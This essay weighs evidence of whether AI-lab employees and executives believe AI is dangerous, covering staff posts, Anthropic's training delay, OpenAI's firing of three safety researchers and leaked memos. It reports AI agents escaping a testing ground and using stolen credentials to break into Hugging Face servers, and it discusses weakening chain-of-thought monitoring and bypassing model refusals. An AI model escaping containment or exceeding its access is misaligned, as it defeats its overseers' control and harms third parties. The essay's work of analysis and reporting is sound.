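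He might have had another motive. Someone who runs an alignment team gets more staff and computing power if his employer thinks the problem is urgent and unsolved. That is a reason to discount slightly what he says about how hard alignment is. This motive explains Wang and Thomas less well, since neither is listed as running a team.

A departing employee who exaggerates is usually trying to hurt the company or win an argument with it, while a current employee who exaggerates is more likely to be trying to help the company or please colleagues, so the same motive would rarely lead both to make false statements. For a reader worried that Coxon had a grudge, Hubinger's reply is therefore more reassuring than a second angry resignation would be, even though Hubinger gave up much less.

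Current staff are also easier to contradict. When Marks writes that concern rises with seniority at his company, hundreds of people know whether that is roughly true, and some would be willing to correct him. But Hubinger could post such things and keep his job, so the posts probably did him little harm at Anthropic. The same posts would be better evidence if they came from an employee of a company that punished staff for them.

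### Did Coxon's post release the others?

Zeteo thought the replies read as if people had long known about the danger and kept it to themselves. That would be preference falsification, which the economist Timur Kuran used to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who took part. In his account, people had mistaken each other's silence for consent.

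Staff who agree with a warning may stay silent until enough other people have spoken. Suppose ten employees privately agree. The first will say so once one other person has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for ten. Nobody speaks, so all ten look contented to an outsider. If a departing colleague then speaks, the first employee follows, then the second, until all ten have spoken. But if the first employee also needs to hear from two others, nobody follows the departing colleague. The employees' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the number who speak up is a poor measure of how many agree.

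According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz described the September replies as a preference cascade of this sort, and the order of the posts gives this some support. Wolfe quoted Hubinger's post, not Coxon's, so at least one reply prompted another. Wang wrote about fifteen hours after Hubinger, and Thomas about five hours after that.

But several of these people had little left to reveal. Amodei, Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had all signed the July petition, which warned that AI might outrun people's ability to control it. On the petition's website, Leo Gao of OpenAI had already written that "the world is locked in a deadly race" and that survival required coordination. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everybody knows and knows that the others know too. In July a worried employee could look up more than a thousand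 colleagues who had signed, so anyone who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone no longer had that reason.

Researchers in general had held the belief even earlier. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" was therefore not an unusual opinion, and he could have voiced it openly before September.

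The cascade theory is probably right about tone, since Coxon's post made it easier to write "kill all humans" where the petition had used "emerging risks". It is probably mostly wrong about belief, because the post doesn't seem to have revealed many people who had been publicly claiming that AI was safe.

Lichtenberg raises the less flattering possibility that people agree because others already have. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. In a related process, an information cascade, people copy those who have already spoken instead of using their own judgement. If that happened here, the later replies add almost nothing to the first. Copying is a poor explanation for Hubinger's reply, because he answered within an hour and a half and has worked on the subject professionally.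 It could explain more of the replies that came a day later, when tens of millions of people had seen his post, though Wang and Thomas also had their own experience to draw on.

Social pressure can also hide doubt. Lambert reports that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly find a "religious energy" in people at the two companies, especially Anthropic. An Anthropic engineer who thought the talk of extinction was silly would have found it hard to say so that week. paddo emphasizes that nobody senior contradicted Coxon, but this silence is weak evidence of agreement if contradiction was unwelcome. Lambert estimates that a substantial group of staff share Coxon's view, and that they may not be a majority.

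### If they believe it, why don't they stop?

Many people can't take the replies at face value. They reason that someone who really thought there was a one in ten chance that her work would help kill every human being, including her own family, would surely quit, so Hubinger and the others who stayed can't really believe it.

Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Commercial pressure explains the behaviour without excusing it. Fear of competitors is the usual justification, and individual employees similarly argue that somebody less careful would take the job if they left. Those who work on safety can add that they are reducing the risk from inside.

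This last reply is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Hubinger studies how to control the models, and it is hard to see how his quitting would make the world safer. A pretraining researcher who makes the next model more capable has to argue that a replacement would do the same work more dangerously, or that the salary and influence will do good later.

Amodei makes Anthropic's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful developer can lower it for everyone by publishing its safety methods and drawing recruits away from careless rivals. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came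 to believe differently, we would stop".

These replies don't have to be correct in order to defeat the objection. It is enough that frightened people find them convincing.

### Two estimates, one decision

The identification problem, that choices depend on wants as well as beliefs, applies to staying as well as leaving. Suppose two employees have the same job and the same values, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%. Each values her pay and interesting work at $300,000 a year more than her next best option. Each would pay $2 million to avoid having contributed to a catastrophe, if one occurred, and values preventing the catastrophe at $100 million. Both think that they are more careful than whoever would replace them, and that their staying removes one hundredth of the risk.

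| | Estimate of 1% | Estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and interest of the work | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Having had a hand in it (estimate × $2 million) | −$20,000 | −$400,000 |
| Being more careful than a replacement (estimate × 1/100 × $100 million) | +$10,000 | +$200,000 |
| **Value of staying** | **+$290,000** | **+$100,000** |
| Value of staying if the replacement would be just as careful | +$280,000 | −$100,000 |

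If a frightened employee and a relaxed one both stay, an observer who sees only that they come to work can't tell them apart. Some people at each level of fear would also leave for other reasons. If 95% of relaxed employees and 85% of frightened ones stay in a given year, a relaxed employee is only about 1.1 times as likely to stay as a frightened one. A reader who had put the chance that a particular employee was frightened at 50% would lower it only to 47% on learning that she stayed.

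The last row shows why people distrust the replies. The relaxed employee would stay even if she thought she was easy to replace, but the frightened one would not. If the frightened employee decided that her care removed less than half of one per cent of the total risk, she would have to give up a job she likes. Half of one per cent is a large share for one person among several thousand. She therefore has a strong reason to overestimate her own importance, and she might do so sincerely.

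It is therefore fair to suspect that employees who fear the technology accept arguments for working on it because those arguments are convenient, but this doesn't cast doubt on the fear itself. An employee who didn't believe in the danger wouldn't need an excuse for staying. If anything, an elaborate justification for working on a dangerous technology is mild evidence that the person giving it is troubled by the danger, though a newcomer may simply pick it up at a company where everyone uses it.

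The argument for a whole company has the same structure. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%. He then supposes that things go well with a chance of about 80% if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and about 60% if anybody else does. If $r$ is the chance that Anthropic gets there first, staying in the race gives a chance of a good outcome of

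$$0.8r+0.6(1-r)=0.6+0.2r$$

Dropping out gives 0.6, so on these numbers Anthropic should keep going however small $r$ is. The conclusion would be the same if the two figures were 99% and 98%. A company that keeps building might therefore think the probability of disaster is 20%, or 1%.

Dearnaley's calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't change the 60%, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If $r$ is one third, staying in the race adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, so it becomes the worse choice if Anthropic speeds everyone up enough to lower that chance by more than 6.7 points. Nobody knows how large that effect is, and Anthropic has every reason to underestimate it. The argument also runs into trouble when several companies use it at once, because they can't all be the most careful. Altman used it about Google in 2015,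 and Anthropic says much the same about its competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to hold that good management and moderate caution can make the risk small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. His saying so is weak evidence that he believes it, since he would need to say it in any case. His promise to stop if he changed his mind is similarly weak, because he doesn't say what event would change it. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic had in February 2026 abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

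### Agreement that cost nothing

If staying barely distinguishes frightened employees from relaxed ones, a reader has to look for conduct that does. Thomas's post may seem to show such conduct. He wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive, and that he expected many colleagues would too.

Nobody had offered Thomas the trade, so he gave up nothing by making the remark. Even if he had been offered it and accepted, that would have told us little about his estimate. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% would be glad to cut it to 1%, and a person who thinks it is 50% would be glad to cut it to 49%, since each gets the same benefit for the same price. Accepting would show that Thomas cares more about survival than about money and thinks the danger is at least 1%, but not whether he thinks it is 2% or 50%.

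Zeteo asked whether the staff would really burn their equity once the company's share sale brought in billions. Anthropic's stock was trading by late November, so staff are becoming able to act on a version of the offer. An employee who is free to sell could give the proceeds to safety research outside the company. That would be a sacrifice rather than just a remark, but it would still show more about what the employee values than about what they think is probable.

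Amodei risked almost as little by agreeing on CNN. The day before, he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued for slowing the rate at which models improve. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about that summer, and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning was much milder than what Hubinger had written four days earlier, though Amodei did say that the damage could grow from there. The contrast slightly supports Coxon's claim about cautious phrasing, but the support is weaker if Amodei has been publicly quoting odds of 15% to 25%.

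The essay also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". paddo concluded that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but recommended the opposite response, without giving anything up himself. This is slightly too harsh, because Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They might embarrass the company, so a chief executive who was only pretending to worry would have had some reason to keep them out.

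Pachocki's call for extreme caution needs the same scrutiny. Nolan reports that on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, noted that Amodei was very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (the initial public offering of its shares). Karpf treated willingness to delay as a test of concern, and Amodei failed it. Postponing the sale would certainly have been expensive. But someone who thinks the safest course is for Anthropic to stay in front would also sell the shares on time, because the company needs money for computing. Amodei's decision not to delay is better evidence that he didn't put caution above everything else than that he wasn't afraid.

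### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

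He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has estimated the effects of these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by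 about four.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had said that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Two or three days is less than 1% of a year, and 37 days is about a tenth of one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the offer to braking from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

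These estimates are a good reason to doubt that the measures will make the world much safer. They are less direct evidence of what Amodei believes, because a sacrifice shows belief by how much someone gives up, even if it achieves nothing. If Anthropic led its closest competitor by three months, six weeks was half its lead, and a company that thought the danger was imaginary would be reluctant to give that up for appearances.

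The real cost was probably smaller, for several reasons. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. One morning's price is noisy, and the stock had just been unusually low, but investors evidently didn't see a disaster. Dearnaley notes that OpenAI had also been forced to slow down by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so even an executive who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might think the security work justified a six-week delay.

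Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had paused at all, since it might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training. Jacob Young replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. That argument is reasonable, and the embedded evaluators make it more likely that a fake pause would be exposed.

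The delay is better evidence of concern than Thomas's post or Amodei's interview, but it still fits a wide range of estimates. Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict on Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders can't easily see.

January could provide a better test. Amodei said Anthropic would wait "at least" six weeks to meet a higher standard of alignment and security. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the model met the standard or the six weeks ran out. If it announces that the model has not met the standard and waits again while OpenAI moves ahead, the further delay will be much harder to explain as publicity.

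## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public and kept their jobs. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside experts, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Employees who resign choose to give up their jobs, but OpenAI made the decision here, so the dismissals are mainly evidence of its priorities.

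### From the Hugging Face break-in to the letter

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents did this to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records, and METR released a detailed report in late August. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that the investigators called their inquiry "brief".

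Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used.

On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Ten days later the company published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". By the next day, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive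 Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) was repeating reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. They also asked it not to make its models harder to monitor. Researchers now catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the three warned that this method was becoming less reliable.

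OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October. The leader "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said in a public statement on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and had followed "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The memo is little better evidence than the public statement, because its author was trying to reassure worried staff during a public row and could agree with the recommendations that day without giving anything up.

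### Two accounts that overlap

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | "Clear policies", which the three violated more than once | OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry, and they followed the norms of the time |
| Korbak's contact with METR | The three's mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator | "Talking to METR was my job" |
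| Balesni's contact with outsiders | No specific public allegation | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang and an executive's email | No specific public allegation | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| A leak to *The Information* | No specific public allegation | They were not the source |
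| The reasons given when they left | An investigation had found violations | Korbak heard only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and got nothing in writing |
| Colleagues | Nobody loses a job for raising concerns | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak |

The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Balesni did share material with people outside OpenAI, and Wang did open a sensitive message in an inbox she no longer needed. The letter's signers wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to stay within the policies, which is weaker than saying he always did. These details make the signers' account more believable, because people inventing a story would probably leave them out. They also make it more likely that an investigator could find a technical violation in at least two of the three cases.

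OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. Korbak says he heard something similar in the meeting, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

### A breach, a punishment or both

The three researchers may have broken an important rule and lost their jobs for it, as anyone else at OpenAI would have. OpenAI may instead have wanted to get rid of them and looked for an excuse. Or they may have committed real but minor violations that the company would have forgiven in people who were less outspoken or had fewer friends outside the company.

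| Prediction | Explanation that makes it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The three seriously broke a written rule | An ordinary breach | No. OpenAI has published neither the rule nor the act |
| Other staff who broke the same rule lost their jobs | An ordinary breach | No, only OpenAI has the records |
| OpenAI stops working with METR | Punishment for outside contact | Yes, and by late November it hadn't |
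| OpenAI limits contact between its staff and evaluators | Punishment, or both | Yes, and it has, but it may have other reasons |
| More outspoken staff leave over similar accusations | Punishment, or both | Partly, if they talk about it |

METR's position is the clearest public test of why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, because they had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to end METR's work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. Under the plan, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This is only weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted METR gone, because dropping METR six weeks after the accusation would have seemed to confirm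 it. If METR had a 95% chance of keeping its role when the dismissals were for an ordinary breach, and a 70% chance when they were a punishment, the news favours an ordinary breach by less than 1.4 to one.

A single inquiry would explain why three people with such different alleged offences lost their jobs in the same week. On 1 September *The Information* published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. If OpenAI went looking for the leaker, it might well have started with the staff who worked on monitoring and talked to outsiders, and found lesser offences in their messages. This is conjecture, since OpenAI hasn't said what prompted its investigation. The three say they had no motive for that leak, because the article undermined their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

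Wang wrote that the three weren't the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman five months earlier. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, whom Tech Brew (2026) names as Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The radio station KFGO reported that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false".

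Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than other employees without knowing how many people it dismisses over sensitive information in total. Dismissing a salesman for leaking seldom makes the news, so these cases may look like more of a pattern than they are. Kolter told the jury in May that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, roughly 2% of its staff. If safety staff lost their jobs over sensitive information at the same rate as everyone else, three such dismissals in a year would imply about 150 across the company, which seems like a lot. However, safety researchers who deal with outside evaluators have far more opportunity than most employees to share something they shouldn't, and one investigation may have caught all three.

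The public facts slightly favour a mixed explanation over either simple one: the researchers committed real violations, and OpenAI punished them unusually severely. The researchers' own account describes possible violations, and dismissal is a harsh response to an email that Wang says she reported herself. This judgement would change if OpenAI had evidence of something worse.

Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI was willing to keep control of its information even if that meant losing people who understood why its newest models were becoming harder to monitor. It dismissed them less than a month after Altman had promised more openness. But guarding secrets closely is consistent with almost any belief about AI. Executives might do it because they feared AI and did not want dangerous methods to spread, or because they were worried only about competition from Google and wanted to protect a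 commercial lead.

The three researchers quoted with approval Pachocki's public remark that the ability to monitor models was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and they did not accuse anyone of faking concern. Balesni complained on X about OpenAI's priorities, saying it had dismissed them for putting safety above its "near-term interests" as a corporation.

### Why the decisive documents stay private

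Korbak's messages to METR, the material Balesni shared and OpenAI's investigation file would probably settle most of the argument. OpenAI can't publish them without revealing the information it says the three mishandled, and a detailed accusation against a named former employee could also lead to a defamation suit. The researchers presumably lost access to their accounts when they left, and if they had kept copies, publishing them would support OpenAI's accusation. METR has its half of the correspondence, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, and it needs OpenAI's cooperation for its next assessments.

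The missing documents are therefore not evidence for either side. OpenAI could still have released its rules on dealing with evaluators as they stood in August, which would show whether they were as clear as it says. It could also write privately to the three with specific allegations. Balesni publicly invited it to do so and predicted that it wouldn't. A company with a strong case would lose little by sending such a letter, though employment lawyers often advise saying as little as possible even then.

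Someone with access to both sides' material could also review it and report a conclusion, as WilmerHale did after Altman's removal. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three wrote to, could commission such a review. A lawsuit would probably reveal more, since discovery brought out Brockman's journal, but many American employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published on 18 November, mentions the dismissals but no legal action. California's whistleblower law might not help Korbak much, because it protects disclosures to certain authorities and METR is not one of them.

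### New terms for outside evaluators

In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Their agreements are the best available evidence of how the company has treated outside contact since the dismissals.

Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found in 2023, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as checking whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors. They may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

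The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and may ask it to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It isn't accepting payment from OpenAI.

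Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

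These terms fall well short of what Altman promised, but they are only weak evidence about the dismissals. OpenAI's principles of 22 September already gave the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them, so some of its caution predates the dismissals. Any company would probably find employee-like access easier to promise in a post than to write into a contract. The agreements also give outsiders more than they had a year ago. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to let the assessors in, but should also say plainly that they don't meet the promise.

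### When a quiet company is hard to read

If the three are right that their former colleagues are frightened, OpenAI's staff will give fewer warnings even if they are as worried as before, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether staff are quiet because they are calm or because they are scared.

The size of this effect depends on how much fear changes behaviour. In an example where all the figures are invented, a safety team has 30 members who decide independently whether to speak out. At an open company, each has a 10% chance of speaking out in a year if the team is alarmed and a 0.5% chance if it is calm. At a company where staff fear dismissal, the chances are 1% and 0.02%.

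| | Open company | Fearful company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarmed team stays silent all year | 4% | 74% |
| Chance that a calm team stays silent all year | 86% | 99% |
| Probability that a silent team is calm, starting from 50% | 95% | 57% |
| How much likelier an alarmed person is to speak than a calm one | 20 times | 50 times |

Fear of dismissal therefore has the opposite effect to legal protection. When employees fear being fired, their silence is almost no evidence that they are unworried, though each warning is more informative. But if nobody speaks, there are no warnings to learn from.

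The embedded assessors could also miss information. A worried employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list must expect the company to learn of her approach to Apollo before she has said anything important. She also knows that Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, says he was dismissed for how he did it. She may decide to say nothing, and an assessor who hears no complaints may wrongly conclude that employees have none.

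There is little public evidence that this has happened. The claim that colleagues are afraid comes from the three researchers, who don't say how many people told them so. NPR's November article quotes criticism of the new terms from Von Arx and Korbak, neither of whom works at OpenAI, but a reporter's choice of sources can't show that current staff are keeping quiet. Apollo's agreement offers a more useful check. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. A report with several such refusals would show that employees were still talking and that OpenAI was unwilling to confirm what they said.

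## Leaked memos and notes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The documents behind the October dismissals are still private, but journalists have obtained other documents from inside both companies. The most useful are two messages that Dario Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff, in July 2025 and February 2026, and the notes and memos that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. Documents like these might show whether executives privately thought AI was much more or less dangerous than they said, but the people who wrote these ones mostly discussed money, rivals and one another.

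### Amodei on Gulf money

On 20 July 2025 Amodei told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and *WIRED* obtained the message. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him as writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He admitted that the plan would enrich "dictators". The American Bazaar quotes him as adding, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

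The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares this with his earlier public argument that "Democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. He was more accommodating in private, but the public remark came first, so he may have changed his mind. An investor also doesn't necessarily get to set terms. In February 2026 he was still publicly presenting Anthropic as a company that gives up money on principle, saying it had forgone "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

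The message is good evidence that he ranked staying at the frontier above keeping autocrats from profiting. It is almost no evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is, because an executive would want the money whether or not he feared AI.

### Amodei on OpenAI's Pentagon deal

Seven months later, Amodei sent a much angrier message to more than 2,000 employees. The 1,600-word message went out on 27 February 2026, within hours of OpenAI announcing its agreement with the Pentagon. Palazzolo, Woo and colleagues (2026) first reported the message on 4 March in *Anthropic CEO*, and The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) directed viewers to the full text.

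The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Amodei judged the deal's safeguards to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model cannot check whether a person is supervising a weapon, or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans. He also wrote that people can often get round a model's refusals just by misdescribing the data.

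Amodei had made much the same points about misuse publicly the day before, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He said that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. In the memo he added that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered exactly this kind of surveillance.

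He was somewhat blunter about safeguards in private, since unreliable refusals are a weakness of both Claude and OpenAI's models. But he wasn't revealing a secret, because researchers had been publishing ways to bypass such refusals for years.

The two texts differed most in what he wrote about people. In public he said that choosing contractors was the department's "prerogative". In the memo he accused Altman of "straight up lies" and wrote that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic because the company hadn't donated or offered "dictator-style praise". Neither text is about AI escaping human control.

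On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was six days out of date. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* plausibly treats the statement as the product of government pressure. Federal agencies were dropping Claude and investors wanted a settlement, so he had reason to apologise whether or not he had changed his mind. But people do write things in anger that they don't believe a week later. He had also taken a conciliatory line at a Morgan Stanley event the evening before the leak, so the leak can't have prompted that stance.

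He withdrew none of his specific claims. He probably believes his argument about refusals, since it doesn't depend on his mood and matches what he had said calmly the day before. His account of Altman's motives is more doubtful.

Altman also used a memo to promise his staff that OpenAI would keep to Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI then accepted the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had refused. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended the agreement by saying it made clear that domestic surveillance would count as unlawful. The company later conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and added restrictions. Altman's private and public words matched here, but he could expect reporters to see both,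 so the match is weak evidence that he was sincere.

### The papers that The New Yorker described

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people over more than a year. Besides Sutskever's memos, they obtained over 200 pages of documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as saying these related to "a close colleague" of Altman. The documents included notes that Amodei kept while he led safety work at OpenAI, before he left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

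In its charter's "merge and assist" clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer and help it if that developer came closer to building AGI safely. Tech Brew reports that keeping this clause was Amodei's first safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. *OpenAI #16*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the magazine's account, in which Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

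Amodei's demand is better evidence of what he believed than either of his later memos. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would be unlikely to use his influence on a clause that might make his employer stop competing. He made the demand three years before ChatGPT came out, when he had no company of his own to promote. It shows that he feared a careless race to AGI, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

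He was more alarmed in the notes than OpenAI was in its public charter, but mostly about its chief executive, Sam Altman. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* quotes him as writing "His words were almost certainly bullshit" and "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

The magazine also reported that when Leike complained that the superalignment team wasn't getting the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it had been publicly promised, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". If Murati said this, at least one senior executive privately regarded a prominent safety promise as empty. That would support the charge that OpenAI overstated what it would do, but it wouldn't show how dangerous she thought AI was.

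In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed making governments compete to fund the company or obtain its technology, an idea insiders called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, then a policy adviser there, told the reporters that the executives didn't dispute that AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, and were asking, in effect, "what if we sold it to Putin?" They dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, and OpenAI calls it one of many ideas it considered. If Hedley is right, the executives took AI's power seriously in private and still gave great weight to raising money.

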